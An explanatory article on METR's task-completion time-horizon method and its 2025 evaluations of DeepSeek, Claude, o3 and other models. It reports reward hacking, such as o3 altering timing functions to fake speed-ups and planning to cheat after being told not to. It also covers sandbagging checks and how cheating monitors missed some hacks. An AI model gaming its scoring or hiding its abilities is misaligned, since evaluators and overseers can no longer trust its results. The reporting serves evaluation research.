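# How METR used task-completion time horizons in its 2025 model evaluations

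## How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. It wanted to measure this ability in terms of how long tasks take humans, because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. By early 2025, the best models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but still could not carry out a substantive project by themselves.

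A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, at which the model's predicted success rate equals a stated level. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had already used the idea on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the full method in March 2025. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 but kept the method.

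### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues drew 170 tasks from three task suites (fixed sets of tasks) and ran every model they could on them. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a human between one minute and about 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each set at eight hours.

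The other 66 tasks, called SWAA for "software atomic actions", are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) fail every task that long. Without SWAA, METR could not have extended the trend line back before 2023.

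Each task needs a human baseline, the measured time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. On HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR uses only the successful attempts and takes their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across its data.

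METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated how long those tasks take. The eight-hour length for RE-Bench tasks is a convention rather than a measurement, because the people who did them were trying to get the best result they could, not to finish quickly.

The time a task takes also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, and the models failed it in all 30 attempts. For this reason, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current results, compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows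 the project.

### Agent runs and the scoring cutoff

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, METR places it in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. In the basic scaffold of the March 2025 paper, the model writes a Python or Bash command and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1 handled tools poorly in this setup, so METR built different scaffolds for them. In the o1 scaffold, the model proposes six possible commands at each step and rates them, and the scaffold executes the one with the best rating.

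Elicitation means adjusting the scaffold and prompts so that a model shows its full ability. METR does this on separate development tasks to avoid tuning an agent to the test. It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

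The token budget, which limits how much text a model may process in one attempt at a task, can also lower a score, because an agent may run out of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it finishes. The paper reports that all the models did better with more tokens, but for most of them the gains levelled off far below the maximum, which suggests that the budget did little to lower their scores.

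Each agent made about eight attempts at each task. The scoring program rates each attempt from 0 to 1, and METR counts it as a success if the score reaches a scoring cutoff. On HCAST, the cutoff is the target the human baseliners had to meet. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so an attempt that gets most of the way to that average still counts as a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, averaged a 58% success rate on HCAST and 4% on RE-Bench.

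When Kwa and colleagues dropped the cutoff and used the raw scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept the cutoff because, on most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than a human-level result half the time. That seems right for a measure whose unit is human work, but it means that a horizon of "one hour" depends partly on the scoring rule.

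A model can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its answer. This is called reward hacking. METR now looks for such attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

### From success rates to a horizon

Tasks in the same family are similar. For example, HCAST has a family of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make another. To keep large families from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

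With these weights METR fits a curve for each model separately, using logistic regression:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task and *t* is the task's human completion time. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit has to find two numbers: *h*, which fixes where along the time axis the curve crosses 50%, and *β*, the slope, which fixes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the two logarithms cancel, σ(0) is one half, and so *h* is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate *p*, solving for *t* gives

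horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). On a graph, one finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

METR emphasizes the 50% horizon partly because it is a parameter of the curve, whereas the 80% horizon also depends on the slope. In a January 2026 note, METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, added as a robustness check, and warns that it is not an independent estimate. METR cannot measure horizons at higher success rates. A 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

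The curve simplifies by assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results without that assumption and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. By that estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

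Failures on very easy tasks cause a different distortion, because they flatten the whole curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR also reports in the note that, until that month, its fitting code mistakenly contained a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. The penalty lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and it affects all of METR's 2025 figures. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

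METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. It samples task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the resulting horizon. METR repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It samples whole families first because a single family can shift many results at once, which a bootstrap over individual attempts would miss.

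The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, although they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and got intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

### Reading one model's figures

In June 2025 METR published a data file along with its evaluation of several DeepSeek and Qwen models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lists a 50% horizon of 54.2 minutes, with an interval of 27.9 to 89.0, and an 80% horizon of 15.2 minutes, with an interval of 5.8 to 30.5. (The March paper had 59 minutes and about 15.) If both estimates come from one curve, they determine its slope, and the curve then yields a prediction for tasks of any length. For a four-hour task, using natural logarithms and the file's unrounded figures:

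1. At the 80% horizon the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. So β × ln(54.23 / 15.16) = ln 4, which gives β = 1.386 / 1.274 = 1.088.
2. Four hours is 240 minutes, and ln(240 / 54.23) = 1.487.
3. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.088 × 1.487 = 1.618.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.618) = 1 / 6.04, or about 17%.

For an eight-hour task, the same steps give a success rate between 8 and 9%. This roughly matches METR's post announcing the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which gives a success rate under 10% for the models of the time on tasks longer than about four hours. The 17% figure is uncertain, however, because keeping the slope fixed and using either end of the interval for the 50% horizon gives 9% or 25% instead.

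A horizon of 54 minutes describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. Readers often mistake it for the time the agent spends working. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's results page illustrates this with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length predicts success well on average, but for a particular task, the kind of work involved may matter more.

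### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues then plotted each leading model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In a revised version of the paper, the doubling time is 207 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter for every model but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 213 days.

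The interval around this trend is much narrower than the one around any single model. A task that is easy for its length tends to be easy for all the models, so a different sample of tasks shifts the whole line up or down but changes its slope little. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

It was harder to tell whether the slope itself was changing. The first version of the paper gives a doubling time of 104 days for models released in 2024, and its fit to 2024 and 2025 together rests on only six models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The gap between the two estimates for 2024 shows that a handful of models can't establish the doubling time precisely, although all of these estimates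 are faster than the long-run trend. Later models supported the speed-up. In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or doubled roughly every three and a half months.

The March 2025 paper extrapolated the trend to a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours). The long-run trend reaches that point between late 2028 and early 2031 (an 80% interval), with a central estimate of late 2029. On the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the most likely dates are in 2027 and early 2028. Errors in the measured horizons have little effect on this forecast. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, a month is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the historical pace. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

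These measurements apply to tasks like those in the suites, which a program can score and which involve no other people. To see how much these limits matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or an environment that changes while the agent works. Each additional point was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower than the task's length would predict. Models had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is some reason to trust the trend beyond the suites. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

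## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: the same models measured on two task suites

METR was already using 50% horizons before it published the paper on March 19, 2025. The *Evaluation reports* list on METR's website dates its reports on DeepSeek-V3 to February 12, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to February 27 and DeepSeek-R1 to March 5. In June METR measured both DeepSeek models again on a larger task suite and got shorter horizons for both. The models had not changed, so the two sets of figures give an idea of how much a horizon depends on the tasks.

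### The first three measurements

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, using copies hosted by a third party. It wanted to know whether they could carry out cyberattacks, automate AI research, or copy themselves and survive on other computers. Because the tasks were all easier than these real activities, METR reasoned that a model could pass them without being dangerous, but that one that failed probably lacked the dangerous abilities.

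In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, METR used 83 tasks that take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours, including the seven from RE-Bench. An attempt at any task counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8, a cutoff that METR acknowledged in a footnote was too high for some tasks and too low for others. METR then fitted a logistic curve with a regularization penalty that discourages steep slopes. The curve crossed 50% at slightly over 30 minutes.

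That figure depended on the scaffold as well as the model. DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same failed action and sometimes made up a command's output. It did poorly in METR's basic scaffold, so METR switched to one called Triframe, which improved its performance significantly. In Triframe, the model writes a plan at each step and then, as in the o1 scaffold, proposes and rates six commands.

METR had less time with GPT-4.5. OpenAI gave it seven days of access to an earlier version of the model and shared some internal test results, and METR ran quick experiments in a scaffold optimized for o1. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) gives a "time horizon score" of around 30 minutes at 50% reliability. METR's results and OpenAI's own benchmark figures both placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, so this evaluation mainly served as an outside check on OpenAI's results.

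DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gives it a 50% horizon of slightly over 35 minutes on 76 tasks. The same report puts DeepSeek-V3 at slightly under 33 minutes, two or three minutes more than in February. In the three weeks between the reports, METR removed several tasks with bugs or noisy scoring, replaced the 0.8 cutoff with a separate one for each task, and started using estimated times for the RE-Bench tasks. Any of these changes could have affected DeepSeek-V3's figure.

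METR found it striking that R1's reasoning added so little, because R1 beats V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But METR also warned that its result was sensitive to the choice of tasks. The gap between the two models had been even smaller on a different set.

METR did not state a confidence interval for any of these horizons. It also looked at an 80% success rate, because AI research might require high reliability, in which case a 50% horizon would overstate what the models could do. In both DeepSeek reports, METR noted that the models kept the same ranking at 80%, but none could do tasks longer than 20 minutes. The 20-minute figure is an upper limit for every model compared, including o1, and not an estimate for V3 or R1.

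METR judged that neither model was likely to speed up algorithmic progress significantly. It based this conclusion about AI research on a separate test of six RE-Bench tasks, not on the time horizon. In that test, METR compared the scores of models and people after a given amount of time. V3 with 8 hours per task did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile, and R1 with 16 hours did about as well as one at the 28th.

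### The June figures

On June 27, 2025, METR published results for six models: V3, R1, their updated versions V3-0324 and R1-0528, and two older Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and also used the very short SWAA tasks. METR checked the transcripts for cheating with a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini and gave flagged attempts a score of zero. The two R1 models had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and the other four had 2 million.

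| | February 2025 | March 2025 | June 2025 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 83 | 76 | 131, plus SWAA |
| DeepSeek-V3, 50% horizon | slightly over 30 min | slightly under 33 min | 18.5 min (8.8–34.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 50% horizon | not measured | slightly over 35 min | 26.9 min (13.7–50.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3, 80% horizon | at most 20 min | at most 20 min | 3.9 min (1.5–8.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 80% horizon | not measured | at most 20 min | 4.3 min (1.7–10.2) |

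V3's 50% horizon was about 44% lower in June than in March, and R1's was about 23% lower. The March figures still lie within the June intervals, though V3's only barely does. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the intervals allow for an entirely new sample of tasks. The old and new suites shared the RE-Bench tasks and probably many others, so their estimates should have differed by less than the intervals allow. METR made the same point about a later change of suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

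The gap between the two models also grew. R1's horizon was about 6% longer than V3's in March and 46% longer in June. METR's surprise that reasoning had helped so little therefore depended on the March tasks. The June figures don't establish that reasoning helped a lot, because the two models' intervals mostly overlap.

The ranking was more stable. In February, METR rated V3 about equal to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ahead of GPT-4o, and behind both o1 and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. This order held in June, when V3's time horizon was 18.5 minutes and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.2. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview in both evaluations. METR called R1 much worse than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March, but in June R1 was only slightly behind, at 26.9 minutes compared with 29.0.

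METR's main safety conclusion in the early reports was that neither DeepSeek model showed dangerous abilities beyond those of existing models. That conclusion depends only on how the models rank, so the shorter horizons in June do not undermine it. GPT-4.5 is not in the June data file, so its 30-minute horizon should be compared with V3's 30 minutes from February rather than V3's 18.5 minutes from June.

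### Why the horizons fell

METR did not explain the fall in June, but elsewhere it has named task changes as a cause of such shifts. Besides the warning in the R1 report, a commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, from April 2025, quotes METR as saying that updates to the task set made its new measurements "not directly comparable" with earlier ones. When METR enlarged the suite again in January 2026, the 50% horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributed the changes in that update mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. V3's 44% fall is within that range.

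Any more specific explanation is inference. The stable ranking suggests that results shifted for all the models. If V3 had done worse because of a faulty host or an unsuitable scaffold, it should have fallen behind the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it didn't. The simplest explanation is that the tasks METR added were harder for models than their human completion times would suggest.

The new short tasks may also have changed V3's horizon, though it is hard to say in which direction. The early suites had no tasks under five minutes, whereas the June suite had tasks as short as one second. Results on very short tasks affect the whole curve, and the fit is imperfect at that end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the March paper, notes a jump in success rates between SWAA tasks and HCAST tasks, which a smooth curve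 cannot follow.

Other differences between the measurements probably mattered little:

- **Token budgets.** V3 had 2 million tokens and R1 had 8 million in both the early reports and the June one.
- **Cheating.** METR confirmed 10 cheating attempts by V3 and 2 by R1 in June, out of 1,048 each, and none of them had earned a full score.
- **The penalty on steep slopes.** The early reports give its strength as 0.1. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the penalty that METR later removed as a mistake, and there the data have a weight of 10 relative to the penalty. These look like two ways of writing the same setting. If so, the penalty was in all the figures and is unlikely to explain the difference between them.
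- **Elicitation.** METR improved R1's scaffold over a period of up to a week before the March report and spent roughly one workday on each model in June. This could have lowered R1's result, but V3's fell further.

A shift of the whole scale would not have widened the gap between V3 and R1, but the widening may be noise. Errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though METR describes the error bars for such comparisons as only "a bit smaller" in its January 2026 note on the method's limits.

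### How far DeepSeek was behind

METR's main finding in June was that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. Readers can check this against the data file METR published with the report. All horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 2024 | 18.2 (9.3–35.0) | 3.2 (1.4–7.4) |
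| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.1 (11.4–40.1) | 4.6 (2.0–9.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29.0 (13.0–58.4) | 4.6 (1.7–11.4) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 (17.8–82.2) | 6.0 (1.9–16.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 (2.3–10.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 (1.1–11.5) |

R1-0528's 50% horizon falls between those of the October 2024 Claude model and o1, which fits METR's finding and implies a lag of six or seven months. But its interval overlaps those of all the other models in the table, as well as those of GPT-4o from May 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so the intervals alone would allow a lag of anywhere from six weeks to a year.

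The earlier reports give some support to the narrower estimate. METR had put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, six months behind the frontier in February and seven months behind in March, so the lag stayed about the same while the horizons changed a great deal. But the three estimates are not independent, since they share tasks and use many of the same models for comparison.

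The difference between Qwen2.5-72B and R1-0528 is clearer. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had a 50% horizon of 5.2 minutes, and its interval of 2.2 to 10.8 minutes lies entirely below R1-0528's. Its horizon was close to the 5.4 minutes of the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year and a half earlier.

R1-0528 has the longest 50% horizon of the four DeepSeek models but the shortest 80% horizon, below even the original R1's 4.3 minutes. In the early reports, models ranked in the same order at both success rates. At 80%, R1-0528 falls between the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which would put its performance level with models from the summer of 2024 instead of the end of that year.

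The reversal comes from the slopes of the curves. On a logarithmic scale each curve is symmetric, so the task length at which it predicts 20% success is as many times longer than the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is shorter:

- For R1-0528, 31.2 / 3.75 = 8.3, and 31.2 × 8.3 = 259 minutes, or about 4.3 hours.
- For R1, 26.9 / 4.33 = 6.2, and 26.9 × 6.2 = 167 minutes, or about 2.8 hours.

R1-0528 thus has the flatter curve, with higher predicted success on long tasks and lower on short ones. It may have failed more often on short tasks, but METR notes that better results on hard tasks can by themselves lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit both ends separately. Scoring cheating attempts as zero may also have contributed a little, since METR found 15 by R1-0528 and only 2 by R1. The two models' 80% intervals nearly coincide, so these figures are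 not evidence that the update made R1 less reliable.

METR's finding about DeepSeek also holds at 80% success, but there it is based on a different model, V3-0324. That model's 80% horizon is 5.3 minutes, between those of the October 2024 Claude model and o1.

METR spent one workday on elicitation for each DeepSeek model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and the intervals do not account for this difference. It cautioned that the DeepSeek models might perform much better with other scaffolds, though it did not expect a larger token budget to help substantially. V3's improvement after the switch to Triframe in February shows how much a scaffold can matter. With more elicitation, the measured lag might have been shorter than six months.

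## Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5: what the confidence intervals allow

METR also tested frontier models, and readers compared each new estimate with the last. It published its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on April 4, 2025, and its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on April 16, the day OpenAI released the models. In December, METR estimated a time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that was about three times as long as o3's, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

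### The April 2025 reports

METR's June 2025 data file lists a 50% horizon of 92 minutes for o3 (95% confidence interval 46 to 169) and 78 minutes for o4-mini (35 to 152). Both estimates are higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes (28 to 89), but both intervals include 54 minutes.

METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2025), the work lasted 15 days and used earlier versions of both models. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results. METR says on its results page that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so 15 days was not long for two models. Using the method from its March paper, METR found horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, longer than it had projected from earlier trends.

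METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it cautioned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance of safety. It saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities, though sandbagging might not show up in the model's outputs.

OpenAI repeats METR's warning in the system card that the new horizons were not comparable with earlier ones. A METR staff member explained why in the discussion of *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. METR had added newer tasks to HCAST, clarified instructions and fixed bugs. It then retested Claude 3.7 on the updated tasks for the report's main chart, and ran o3 and o4-mini on the original tasks for the chart of the long-run trend. Each chart therefore compared models on the same tasks, but figures from one chart are not directly comparable with figures from the other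 because the charts used different task suites.

The models had different token budgets. A commenter in the same discussion read the report as giving o3 and o4-mini 16 million tokens per HCAST attempt and Claude 3.7 only 2 million. The staff member replied that METR had chosen 2 million as enough to avoid limiting a model's performance and mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, but conceded that the choice might be out of date.

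In the revised version of the March paper, Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at 110 minutes instead of 92. The new figure is well inside o3's confidence interval. The reason for the change is unclear, but METR ran both an early version of o3 and the released one, and used two versions of HCAST, so a different set of runs could account for it. The number of tasks does not explain it, because METR's January 2026 table lists o3 at 94 minutes on a suite that also has 170 tasks.

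### Why o3 led on time horizon and did poorly on RE-Bench

The April report also charted results on RE-Bench, where o3 did badly. The forum post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* asked how one model could have the longest horizon and such weak scores, and whether the trend was about to break down. A METR researcher replied that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks longer than an hour that Claude 3.7 had almost always failed, including a few longer than four hours that no earlier model had done well on. The researcher guessed that the models' training tasks had been more like HCAST than RE-Bench. Another reply pointed out that the RE-Bench chart covered only five tasks, while the horizon estimate used almost 200.

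METR's scoring also helps explain the result. Claude 3.7 had reached the scoring cutoff in only 4% of its RE-Bench attempts, so even very low scores there could hardly put o3 behind it. Claude 3.7 had also failed most of the longer HCAST tasks, so even a few successes on them could raise o3's horizon above Claude 3.7's.

Reward hacking probably lowered o3's RE-Bench scores further. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found hacking attempts in roughly 1% of all of o3's runs and gave successful attempts a score of zero. In one RE-Bench task, which involves making an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded almost no elapsed time.

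In June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that the early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. METR suggested that seeing the whole scoring program on RE-Bench tasks may have given the model the idea of bypassing it and made doing so easier. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the scaffolds were different. At these rates, scoring hacks as zero could noticeably lower a RE-Bench average while barely affecting an HCAST average.

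Scoring cheating runs as zero is fair for a measure of completed work, but it may understate o3's ability, because o3 might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR could not rely on instructions to prevent cheating, since o3 still planned to cheat in most of its runs on one task where METR told it not to. Any hacks that METR missed would have raised the horizon. When METR tried its two detection methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model, both caught the same two hacks, but one method missed two more and the other missed one.

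### Two models do not make a trend

A reader can turn any two horizons into a doubling time by multiplying the number of days between the releases by ln 2 and dividing by the logarithm of the ratio of the horizons. The results vary enormously:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3.** The releases were 51 days apart, and the horizon rose from 54.2 to 92 minutes. The ratio is 1.70, so the doubling time is 51 × 0.693 / 0.529, or about 67 days.
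- **GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.** OpenAI released these models 104 days apart, in August and November 2025. In its report on the second, METR put the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The ratio is 1.18, and the doubling time is about 430 days.

Small changes in the time-horizon estimates have a large effect on the calculated pace of progress. Taken literally, these figures would mean that progress slowed to less than a sixth of its earlier pace within months. But in January 2026 METR listed the same two OpenAI models at 138 and 173 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 320 days.

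The confidence intervals allow a wide range of growth rates. If the errors in the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for the ratio of o3's horizon to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would run from 0.71 to 4.06. At the top of that range, horizons would be doubling every 25 days, and at the bottom they would be shrinking.

However, the errors are not independent, because METR tested both models on the same tasks, and a task that is easy for its length tends to be easy for both. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, an illustrative value, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 1.14 and 2.52. That would be enough to conclude that o3 was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the doubling time could still be anywhere from about 38 to 260 days.

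Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally capable. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the published figures leave out the correlation between the estimates, which is needed to compare them. The better evidence that o3 is more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is that it solved long tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost always failed, since that compares the models task by task.

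The April 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* overlooks this. It argues that METR's evaluation fails to separate GPT-4 from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an obviously better model released 15 months later, because their confidence intervals overlap substantially. In METR's original measurements, the intervals overlap only slightly, with GPT-4's running from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 9.3 to 35.0. Even a larger overlap would not have settled whether the evaluation separates the two models. The post is more convincing when it says that the evaluation is too noisy to show trends over short periods.

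The evidence that progress had sped up by April 2025 came from comparing o3 with the whole series of earlier models. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the old trend had continued. The result also held when they used raw scores instead of the scoring cutoff.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the shortage of long tasks

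METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page on December 19, 2025, without a full report. The post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces the announcement, which gives a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate was the longest time horizon METR had published by then. METR said the upper end of the interval probably did not reflect the model's real ability, because the task suite had too few long tasks to rule out very high values.

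METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to estimate where the curve falls to 50%, and the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR resamples the task families to calculate the interval, each family is missing from about 37% of the samples. If a sample lacks several families of long tasks that Opus 4.5 failed, it contains few failures on long tasks, and the estimated time horizon becomes much longer. The many shorter tasks prevent an equally large error at the lower end of the interval.

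The curve for Opus 4.5 was also unusually flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. This implies a slope of about 0.58, compared with 1.09 for Claude 3.7. On a flat curve, a small change in success rates moves the 50% horizon a long way. If a different sample of tasks raised the success rate at each model's current 50% horizon to 62%, with the slope unchanged, Claude 3.7's horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.6 and that of Opus 4.5 by about 2.3.

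A commenter on the announcement noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks between 2 and 4 hours long but about half of those between 4 and 16 hours. A curve that can only fall as tasks get longer cannot fit this rise. The rise may be due more to which tasks are in each group than to the model.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a January note, one of the March paper's main authors asks readers to take the interval seriously. The author had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they were widening as models approached the limit of the suite.

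*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, made the most detailed criticism. It points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were mostly between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 had failed all the tasks between two and four hours, but the post counts just six of these, most of them cybersecurity contests. Because METR had published the topic of every HCAST task, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, perhaps without meaning to.

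METR agreed about the shortage in its January note, writing that the number of tasks was originally fine but was becoming a problem because the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours. It defended the long-run trend as the paper's main result, which depends much less on any one model's horizon. This is a good defense of the six-year trend, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of that trend.

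METR later recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose full text is public. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, which suggests that models had not simply memorized public tasks. But developers could still have trained models on similar problems, because the topics of the private HCAST tasks are also public.

A commenter on the o3 evaluation foresaw the shortage in April 2025, calculating that if horizons doubled every three and a half months, they would reach 16 hours in another year and HCAST could no longer measure them. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

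### How later revisions changed the 2025 estimates

Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, was METR's first attempt to fix the problem. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

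| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
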